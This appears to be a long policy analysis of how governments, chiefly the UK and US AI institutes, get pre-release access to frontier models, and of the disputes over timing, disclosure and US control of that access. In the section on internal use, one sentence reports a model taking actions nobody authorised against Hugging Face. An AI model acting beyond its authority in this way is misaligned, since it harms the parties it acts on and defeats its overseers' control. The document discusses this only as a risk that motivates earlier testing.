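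| Llama 4 (Meta), April 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Nolan and Kahn, on the safety report |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI), 2025 | Not stated which | Not stated | Not stated | LLMBase |
| Grok 4 (xAI), July 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | TIME, on the missing safety report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), November 2025 | UK | Not stated, but on a pre-release snapshot | Not stated | AISI |
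| Mythos Preview (Anthropic), April 2026 | UK | Before general release | Not stated | Stephenson Harwood |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), 2026 | UK; the US government also had access | US access before; UK timing not stated | Not stated | OpenAI and Digital Watch |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September 2026 | UK | Before, with follow-up work still under way at launch | Not stated | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), November 2026 | UK | Before | Four days for one cyber test | OpenAI, on timing; Diario TI, on dates |

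Only one of the table's twelve rows says how long testing lasted, and it covers a single test, so the table cannot show whether testing periods have grown or shrunk. The table also over-represents companies that publicise their tests. Every listed test that clearly came before a release involved Anthropic or OpenAI, but Google DeepMind has worked with the UK institute since November 2023, and some of that work may have preceded releases missing from the table.

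### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released the model on 25 March 2025, calling it "experimental", and published no safety report with it. Within days it gave access to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, saying on X that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap".

On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to Nolan and Kahn, the spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the British or American institute had received it. The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google would publish its safety test results at the production launch because this was an experimental release, meant to try the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. But Google had already opened the model to the general public, so the release was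 not a limited trial.

Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 Pro in stages. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Accounts put its length at six or eight pages, with a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added the results of specific evaluations and mentioned "third-party external testers", without naming them. A longer report appeared in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

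Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the model family's outside testers as civil society and commercial organisations and mentions no government among them. Google paid the testers for their time and gave them "a number of weeks" with a version labelled Preview 05-06. They could turn the safety filters down or off, but only as far as the settings on AI Studio, Google's developer platform, allowed. Their access was partial because they could only prompt the model and did not test the final version.

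The testers working on cyberattacks found the model markedly more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro, while those working on chemistry and biology found its answers often accurate but too general to help an attacker. In its own tests, Google also found a significant rise in the model's usefulness for cyberattacks, and it responded by testing more often and speeding up work on protections. It judged that the model had not reached any of the company's danger thresholds. Cyberattacks are among the risks the UK institute knows best, and it could have checked that judgement before the model's public release.

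On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive. The signatories, 60 according to press reports and 63 on the letter's web page, came from both houses at Westminster and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the government agencies and outside groups that test each release, with exact dates.

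Google told Nolan that its development process includes "rigorous safety checks", that the UK institute and other outside testers take part in them, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Anyone who read only that statement would probably assume that the institute had tested the model before its release. Google gave TIME the same statement but added that it had shared the model with the institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the institute received it only after 25 March.

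TIME's account doesn't give the date of the handover or a reason for the delay. If the institute received the model in April or May, that may have been before Google declared the finished version generally available. In that case the test was part of development, as Google's statement implied, but it still came too late to influence the decision to give the public access to the model.

### Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments

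Sixteen companies, including Google, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In paragraph I of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, the companies undertake to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". They should also consider "results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", such as evaluations by independent evaluators or "their home governments".

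A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Google signed under that name, so its home government is that of the United States, even though its AI division is based in London. A signatory can also consider results from other bodies its home government thinks appropriate, which could include the UK institute. But the paragraph does not oblige a company to give the institute a model, before or after release.

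Sharing the model late did not by itself break paragraph I, because Google claims to have run its own tests before release and the commitments let it decide when outside evaluations are appropriate. On this point, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by the campaign group PauseAI, argues only that Google violated the spirit of the paragraph. It cites Google's first safety report, which came nearly a month after the release and left out external testing.

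The case is stronger under paragraph VIII, in which the companies commit to explaining "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models' risks. Under this wording, a company may involve no government, but it must disclose that. In April Google did not answer journalists' direct questions, and the campaigners found no answer in the reports it published through June. The campaigners call this an explicit violation, while Nolan and Kahn called it a potential one.

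On balance, Google failed between April and August 2025 to keep its promise to disclose outside testing, though it did not break a promise to allow that testing. Google could reply that paragraph VIII sets no deadline and that it did eventually explain. But if a company can explain whenever it likes, the promise is worth very little to anyone deciding whether to trust a new model. Paragraph VII, on public transparency, exempts sensitive commercial information, but it is hard to see what trade secret Google would have revealed by confirming whether the institute had received the model.

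The dispute over the word "experimental" matters because the text doesn't define deployment. It defines frontier AI by how a model's capabilities compare with those of the most advanced models, and makes no exception for trial versions. The parliamentarians' reading is more natural, since people can misuse a public model whatever its developer calls it.

Google had also pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major public releases that were more powerful than the current state of the art, and it later accepted a similar code from the G7 countries. These pledges also concern publication rather than access for testers. Even the memorandum that Google DeepMind agreed with the British government in December 2025 promises only "priority technical access", with no timing, so Google could repeat the events of March 2025 without departing from it.

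### Reports of shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently been given just days for evaluations. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compared this with six months for GPT-4 and cited the new o3 model as the example. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

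These three accounts summarise the same newspaper story, so they do not confirm one another. None states how long a government institute had. The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change, since better tools and automated tests let a team do more in a week than it could in 2023.

Outside testers may still get only a few days with a flagship model. Apollo Research, a private tester, had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

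How much a tester can do in that time depends on the type of test. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, divides its testing into three tiers, which the institute called a work in progress.

| Tier | Main methods | Time the institute expected |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days to run; one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
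| Standard | Manual work to draw out abilities, new methods of attack, some expert testing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

By these estimates, testers can run the light tests in less than a week but cannot also check and report the results in that time. The institute warned that the light tests have low accuracy and may miss a model's most advanced abilities. It planned to run a longer test if they produced a worrying result. A developer that allows five days therefore gives testers time to find a warning sign but not to investigate it before launch.

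OpenAI faced a similar complaint about Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025. It published the safety report 22 days after launch, the same delay as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to TIME, the company said it had done "rigorous safety testing". That may be true, but outsiders had nothing to check it against until the safety report came out.

### Why access comes late

Commercial competition is the best-supported explanation. Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt growing pressure to be first. According to the Center for AI Safety, people at the companies were already worried in 2024 that government testing would slow releases. Google's use of "asap" also suggests this pressure.

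Yet Google can delay a release when it chooses. SecurityBrief reported that the company took what it called "extra time" for safety evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think, a version built for harder reasoning, and offered it to trusted testers before making it widely available. Companies set their own launch dates, so they can allow time for testing before launch if they want it.

The evidence that fear of leaks causes delay is weaker. In 2024 people at the companies said testing might expose trade secrets, but the newsletter that reported their concern gave no example of a leak. The fear makes most sense for model weights, which the developers had already refused to hand over. It is less convincing when testers use a model on the developer's own computers, as Google let its commercial testers do. Even so, early access reveals that a model exists and how capable it is, and a company might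 reasonably want to keep that from rivals until launch.

Developers also keep changing models until late in the process. Gemini 2.5 Pro had versions labelled 03-25, 05-06 and 06-17. If the labels are dates, Google replaced the model every six weeks that spring. An elevated test lasting several weeks could take up most of the time before a version was replaced, and the report might appear after customers had moved to the next one. Google's outside testers tested the middle version so that the company could have early findings, and they never tested the last one.

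This shows why a test of the final version is hard to arrange, but not that the final version was ready only days before launch. Developers seldom publish when they finish a model. The difficulty of testing the final version also does not explain the missing test in March, because an institute could have examined an earlier version and then repeated a few checks on the one Google released.

The testers may cause some of the delay, since a small team may have to decline a model or start late. The institute named "tight timelines" as a key challenge in October 2024, and its more demanding work depends on scarce experts. It wrote that expert testing takes much more human effort than automated testing and that studies with human participants are too slow to cover every risk.

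However, limited staff probably does not explain the delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The institute gave priority to systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art, and Google advertised that this model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". In the statements that Nolan and TIME reported, Google also did not blame the institute for the delay.

The last cause is disagreement over what counts as a new model. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". Its newer reasoning models, such as o3, scored higher on many benchmarks. The Seoul text partly supports this argument, since it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But a company that applies this definition strictly can leave out every model except its best, including some that more people use than the best one.

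Google planned to issue its full safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, worried that this would leave out versions adapted for uses such as coding or cybersecurity. Fortune reported his concern that such versions can behave very differently from the original model. Google also concentrated its outside safety testing on its most capable models with the largest gains, and by June 2025 it had done none on its cheaper Flash models.

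The UK institute takes a broader view of what to test. It suggested retesting a model after a significant update, or when its developer adds a tool such as web search, increases the amount of text it can handle, or lets customers train it further. By that standard, many products that their developers would not call new models should be tested. GPT-6.2 Astra's speed on Zero Energy showed how much a model can change even when its version number changes only slightly.

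A developer can use labels in the same way to postpone a test. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, September 2025) described worry among civil society groups about Google's "novel way to release new models". In a later edition of its model card *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google used the name "Experimental (03-25)" for a model it had previously called "Preview". If a developer can give the same model either name, it can decide when a rule that starts at the "preview" or "production" stage applies.

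### Use inside the company before release

All these disputes concern a public launch, but a developer's staff often start using a model much earlier. Suppose engineers begin using one in January, an institute receives it in the last week of March, and the company launches it in early April. The institute has tested the model before release, as promised, but for almost three months the model was writing code and perhaps running experiments on the company's own systems before any government examined it. If the company never releases the model, a test tied to the launch never happens.

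Some dangers are greatest in those months. A model may take actions that nobody authorised, as OpenAI's did when it attacked Hugging Face. Someone may steal it. It may also speed up AI research so much that the company's safety work falls behind. A model reaches Google's danger threshold for this last possibility if it makes AI progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020 to 2024. A company could cross that threshold through internal use alone.

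Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on five machine-learning research tasks that would each take a skilled person several hours. Its paper *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model's best attempts scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. Google concluded that the model probably could not speed up research enough to reach the threshold, partly because the tasks were short and needed little background knowledge. But Google had no dedicated test for that threshold and based its conclusion on a test designed for a different one. An outside check would have been most useful while only Google's researchers were using the model.

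The Seoul commitments do cover this period. Companies are to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", and to share details that they cannot publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", again as appropriate. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) examines what companies should tell the public and what they should tell only trusted bodies before training begins. A government that knew when a large training run would start could book staff and prepare tests months ahead, even if it could not yet see the model.

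Access during development would go further. In 2024 the UK institute proposed testing at intervals across a model's life, including when a model passes the previous state of the art during training. Anthropic has described giving government teams access at various stages of development, so this is possible. To make it routine, a developer would have to tell the institute when a model reaches such a point and when staff begin to use it, because these dates, unlike that of a public launch, may be known only to the developer.

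## The United States government as a gatekeeper in 2026

Until 2026 each developer largely decided which governments saw an unreleased model and when, but that year the White House began to influence both decisions. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to bring powerful models to the federal government while still developing them. By late September his officials had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A company could lawfully refuse either request.

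### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The executive order directs federal agencies and places no duty on developers. Section 3 gave three agencies 60 days to design a review process for frontier models: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defence Department's electronic intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They had to consult several White House officials and, through the director of NIST, the Commerce Department (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3 does not mention the US institute.

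The agencies first build a classified benchmark to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They then need a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. Because only cyber capabilities count, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process, although the US institute could still examine it under its own agreements with developers.

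A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which receive the model early to help protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

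The 30-day period ends when the first trusted partner receives the model. Press summaries often count back from the model's release instead. Suppose a company plans to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government's access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public launch. It could also begin on 28 September, because the order sets a maximum period but no minimum. The order also sets no time limit for deciding whether a model is covered, which officials presumably have to do before access begins.

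Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department had used against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If the agencies asked to keep a model for 45 days, its developer could release it anyway but could not sue them for breaking the 30-day limit.

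### The draft with a 90-day window

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order at a ceremony in May but called it off at the last minute. "I didn't like certain aspects of it", he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), which added that several prominent technology executives had reportedly pushed back. Trump said he cancelled because he did not want the federal government to slow innovation.

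*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model before trusted partners received it, while some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The signed order also added the commerce secretary to the officials the three agencies must consult.

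Developers work so quickly that they might replace a model before the government finished a ninety-day review of it. Google, for example, repeatedly replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with newer versions in the spring of 2025.

Accounts differ on whether the draft would have required developers to take part. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, wrote that the draft "called on" them to make covered models available, which could mean a request or a demand. The Washington Times (2026) described early access as voluntary in both versions and presented the signed order's ban on licensing as the difference between them. An editor's note in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) described the signed text as "nearly identical" to a draft Politico had published on 22 May.

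Review was probably voluntary in the draft too. BGR did not list a change from compulsory to voluntary review among the notable differences, and a firm that lobbies for companies is unlikely to have missed one. It did not list the ban on licensing either, so that clause may already have been in the draft.

### A framework that only participants can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details on 4 August, the day officials briefed the industry. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions, who said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would show it only to companies in the process. A developer without an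 invitation would therefore have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported no sign of when it might appear. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and found the process "productive".

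The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the administration had created a regulatory process without any legislation or legal authority. The complaint is overstated if the process is truly voluntary, since an agency needs little special authority to test a product that its maker offers. It is stronger if officials are deciding which customers a company may supply.

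The White House replied that parts of the evaluation were classified. A spokesperson said that the other parts being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

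The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, with an index describing each withheld record. Bot Mutiny, a small website, summarised both in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and claimed it could release no part of any of them. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order from 24 May, which the government cited as its record on legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI developers, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release.

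The first message went out 36 days before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners while the agencies were still working out the rules. The government wrote that it withheld the messages because the names derive from confidential customer lists sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. Developers apparently propose customers, and officials approve them. Allen claims that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can have them. This evidence supports the part about customers, but nothing in the index shows that officials have also blocked a release.

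There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but acknowledges that a published benchmark would help an adversary work out which attacks the government can detect. *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a Semafor column, argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the real purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start. The government would want to keep what it learned about cyberattack and defence private anyway.

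These reasons justify withholding test questions and scores, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding the rules on how a company joins, how long a review takes and what makes a customer trustworthy. One exemption the government claimed for the framework protects internal deliberation and legal advice, and is poorly suited to a finished document that officials had gone over with companies. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal, and there is no sign that the government had published the framework by early December.

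### The NSA's two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists objected in October that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The order is ambiguous on this point. The three agencies are to build the benchmark and determine the threshold, but "such a determination" belongs to the NSA's director, which could mean the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. The criticism holds on any reading because the NSA also helps build the benchmark.

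A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model reach customers without a review, while one set too low would delay ordinary models for a review they don't need. The order provides for sharing assessments "as appropriate", so a developer might learn its own score, but could not tell whether the NSA had treated a competitor the same way. Hickok pointed out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

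The Federation proposed an outside check by research centres that already work under defence contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' money and would gain nothing from a particular result. They also have secure buildings and suitable staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

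These centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government, because the Defence Department, which includes the NSA, would select them and already pays for their work. They could still catch technical errors, such as a test that a model fails only because it lacks the right tools. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would be easier to arrange. A water company could then learn how to qualify, and a firm that lost out to a rival could see why.

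The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questioned whether the agencies have enough staff for the work. The administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. The White House's latest budget proposal would cut another $700 million from the agency. A weakened CISA would leave the NSA with even more influence over the benchmark, regardless of how the order divides the work.

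### How voluntary the reviews are

Lawyers who advised companies on the order accepted that it was voluntary on paper but doubted that it would be so in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it voluntary "in form" but wrote of "mandatory implications", pointing to the NSA's classified benchmarks and a review period that the government manages. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, read it as a signal that models with advanced cyber capabilities may require closer coordination with the government. Taft, another law firm, told clients in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that taking part "may become an industry norm".

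Such a norm could become hard to resist. Once several developers have submitted their models, a bank or hospital might ask other developers why they have not. A company that watched the government's dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026 might also treat a White House invitation as close to an instruction.

Even so, the lawyers were predicting in June how companies would behave under a framework that did not yet exist. The best test would be whether a developer that declined a review and released its model suffered for it. No such case is publicly known, though one could have gone unnoticed because companies need not disclose whether they took part. The messages clearing trusted partners are stronger evidence of government control, since they show that developers received, and may have waited for, official approval of their own customers.

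It is also unclear how many models the reviews cover. According to the Semafor column, people familiar with the matter told Politico that the vetting would apply only to American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. Allen said the framework applies to models whose developers do not release their code. If both accounts are right, the framework would not cover Chinese models or American open-weight ones.

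### The hold on British access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and offered it only to approved partners. American testers had received it before the launch, but the UK institute had not. Kelly described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. If press reports from April 2024 were right, however, Anthropic had also left it out for Claude 3.

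Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to the model. He added that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and could still test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". British officials who spoke to the Financial Times were more worried, and suggested that American technology companies were becoming more protectionist.

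On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. Most other coverage repeated Politico's story, but Bloomberg added confirmation from a British official in a report that Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House and Anthropic did not immediately reply.

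The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who had spent that week at the United Nations proposing that the institute take a leading role in AI regulation and safety, with Britain as an "honest broker" between other countries. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

It is not certain that the White House's request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated that it did, but Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, and no public account gives the date of the request. Anthropic may instead have withheld the model as a precaution, because the US government had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

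An American official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". GPT-6 Astra seems to fit that policy only if American testers had finished with it before the UK institute received it. This is possible, since OpenAI did submit Astra for federal review. In that case, a developer that left enough time could satisfy both governments before a launch.

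The hold ended as informally as it had begun. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters relayed this in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) but got no immediate comment from Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the news in a speech the next day. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while he partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives.

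The reversal came 40 days after Mythos 5.1 launched. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit.

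His caution was justified, because officials had made and dropped the request without publishing a rule and could make it again in the same way. His confidence was at least partly justified too, because OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. There seems to be no similar public evidence for an Anthropic model since the reversal.

### The American security argument

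A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to examine new models and make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A serious argument for waiting is that a model that can break into hardened networks can also show defenders which networks are weak, and they need time to repair them. Each additional organisation with access during that time could also leak a dangerous method.

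Repairs can be slow, so a head start is far more useful with a system to coordinate them. Two pilot projects in the British government used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and Narayan said that officials were still working to fix them faster. Under Executive Order 14409, the Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse that checks newly discovered flaws and coordinates the repairs.

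The United States can also claim some right to test American models first, because the Bletchley statement left it to each government to ensure the testing of models developed in its own country. Britain would find it hard to object to this claim if the UK institute received Google DeepMind's next model before any foreign institute did.

The argument does not fully explain why the UK institute had to wait. Its testers generally work without the weights, so they could leak only what they learned, and Britain is a close intelligence partner that had shared test results with the US institute since 2024. Delaying the British tests also puts Americans at risk, because customers may use a product for longer before anyone reports a flaw in its safeguards.

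The administration could have protected its head start with a narrower request. It could have let British testers start at the same time and asked them to hold back any attack method until American defenders were ready, or it could have set a date for the American review to end. Without an end date, a request to go first can turn into exclusion. If American testers take most of the time before a launch, the UK institute gets the model when the public does. The institute was worse off with Mythos 5.1, because selected American organisations had access to the model while it had none.

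### The US institute's lost directors and halted reports

The US institute was losing its leaders while the White House took a larger part in testing. The order had also assigned the new benchmark to other agencies, so the institute could influence it only through the director of NIST.

According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Collin Burns as director in April after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Burns's background could have created a conflict of interest, since he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. But the administration was also in open dispute with Anthropic at the time, and it could presumably have checked his work history before appointing him.

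Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official described his appointment as interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, his departure is less alarming than a sudden resignation would be. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, became acting head and had already spent several weeks looking at candidates for the permanent post. It was still vacant on 8 November, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

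The same story is the main source for the claim that the institute now reports informally to the White House. The two former officials who made the claim asked for anonymity to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, so it is unclear whether the claim is true or what it means in practice. Informal reporting could mean regular briefings, which would be normal for a body that tests models for national security risks. It would be far more serious if political appointees could edit the institute's findings, but the former officials did not allege that.

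Outsiders cannot tell which of these is happening, because the institute has published no new assessments since June. When it did publish them, other researchers could compare them with a developer's own claims or with British results on the same model. They could also have noticed if the institute's conclusions became gentler after a change in who received its reports. Without publication, the institute's staff also have no public record to point to if someone accuses them of bending to pressure.

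Before Congress took up the matter in August, OpenAI, one of the companies the institute tests, had publicly asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

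## Whether dependence on goodwill softened what governments asked for

Some critics suspect that the institutes keep developers cooperative by asking for little, and that ministers protect the arrangement by delaying laws the developers would dislike. In 2026, OpenAI asked the government to strengthen the body that tests its models. It may have wanted better tests, but it may also have found the existing ones undemanding.

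In *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, came close to arguing that dependence on goodwill softened what governments asked for. Many of the evaluators it interviewed thought current tests suited companies better than the public or regulators. But the institute blamed commercial incentives inside the companies, which is not evidence that government testers were lenient. Such evidence would be hard to find, because there is usually little record of requests that governments decided not to make.

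### The argument in four steps

The argument is that testers need access to unreleased models, which developers can refuse to give. Strict demands make refusal more likely, so testers, and the ministers they work for, ask for less than they would if their access were secure. Each step could be wrong even if the others are right.

| Step | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
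|---|---|---|
| Testers need future access | Findings that only unreleased or reduced-safeguard models could yield | Equally useful findings from models anyone can use |
| Developers can refuse | A refusal that brought no legal penalty | A law or contract that compels access |
| Strict demands make refusal more likely | A developer cutting or narrowing access after a harsh report or demand | Access continuing after one |
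| Testers and ministers ask for less as a result | A document or witness showing that someone dropped a demand for this reason | Strict demands made while access was still voluntary |

There is good evidence that AISI needs early access to models and that companies can refuse it. AISI has listed early access to leading models, alongside its £66 million annual budget, among the resources that let it work quickly. Anthropic broke no law when it launched Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to the institute.

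It is not clear that strict demands lead developers to refuse access, or that any government asked for less because it feared a refusal. The best-documented retreat is the British government's decision in 2023 to drop its request for model weights. This is only partial evidence that governments softened their requests to keep developers' goodwill, because TIME reported that officials had found they could run their tests without the weights.

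### A bargaining illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an institute wants a guaranteed thirty days with every new model. It values winning that demand at 10 and its future access at 60. The developer will either accept or end the relationship. If *p* is the chance that it ends the relationship, the demand pays on average only when

10 × (1 − *p*) > 60 × *p*

so *p* must be below 10/70, or about 14%.

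Now suppose a law would preserve 80% of the access after a refusal. The institute would lose 12 instead of 60, and the highest chance of refusal at which it would still speak up would rise to 10/22, or about 45%. An institute that put the chance of refusal at 30% would speak up only if the law existed.

Developers can usually take the milder option of declining the demand and carrying on as before, in which case the institute neither gains nor loses anything. If the institute sees only a 30% chance of acceptance, the demand is worth making without the law only when the chance of losing access is below 5% (10 × 0.3 ÷ 60). The law raises that limit to 25%.

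By ending the relationship, the developer would also lose benefits such as free security testing, the good opinion of officials and some protection against legislation. Suppose that loss is 25 units, compared with 15 in delay and staff time for meeting the demand and 5 for declining it politely. The developer would decline politely, since ending the relationship would make sense only if it discouraged enough later demands to make up for the extra loss of 20. On these numbers, the institute risks little by asking, and if it doesn't ask, it has probably misjudged the developer.

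The illustration treats access as all or nothing, but a developer can give later notice or fewer days without announcing a refusal. It includes only one developer, although others would be watching and might copy a refusal or use it to look responsible by comparison. It also leaves out the possibility that another government will interrupt access however modest the tester's demands are, as the White House did in September 2026.

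It also assumes that the institute values access exactly as much as the public does. Staff who joined to work on unreleased models might value access at well over 60, and so ask for less than the public would want.

Finally, it assumes the legal protection already exists. A government has to seek that protection while its testers still depend on developers' consent, so the request itself might lead developers to refuse access.

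### What the institutes publish

The UK institute's first published results are the most consistent with the suspicion that governments asked for less because they depended on companies' goodwill. In May 2024 the institute reported on five language models already in public use, calling them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders didn't know the models' names or whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

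According to the AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, the model it called Green complied with up to 28% of a private set of harmful requests without anyone trying to trick it. When the institute used simple attacks on four of the models, each complied with almost every request at least once in five attempts. The institute gave every developer the detailed findings on its own model, so Green's maker learned of the problem, but Green's customers had no way of knowing that the results were about the model they used.

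Secrecy about unreleased products can't explain why the institute identified the five models by colour, since people could already use all of them. The institute also had a reason to be tactful, because the press had reported a month earlier that most leading developers were not giving it models before release.

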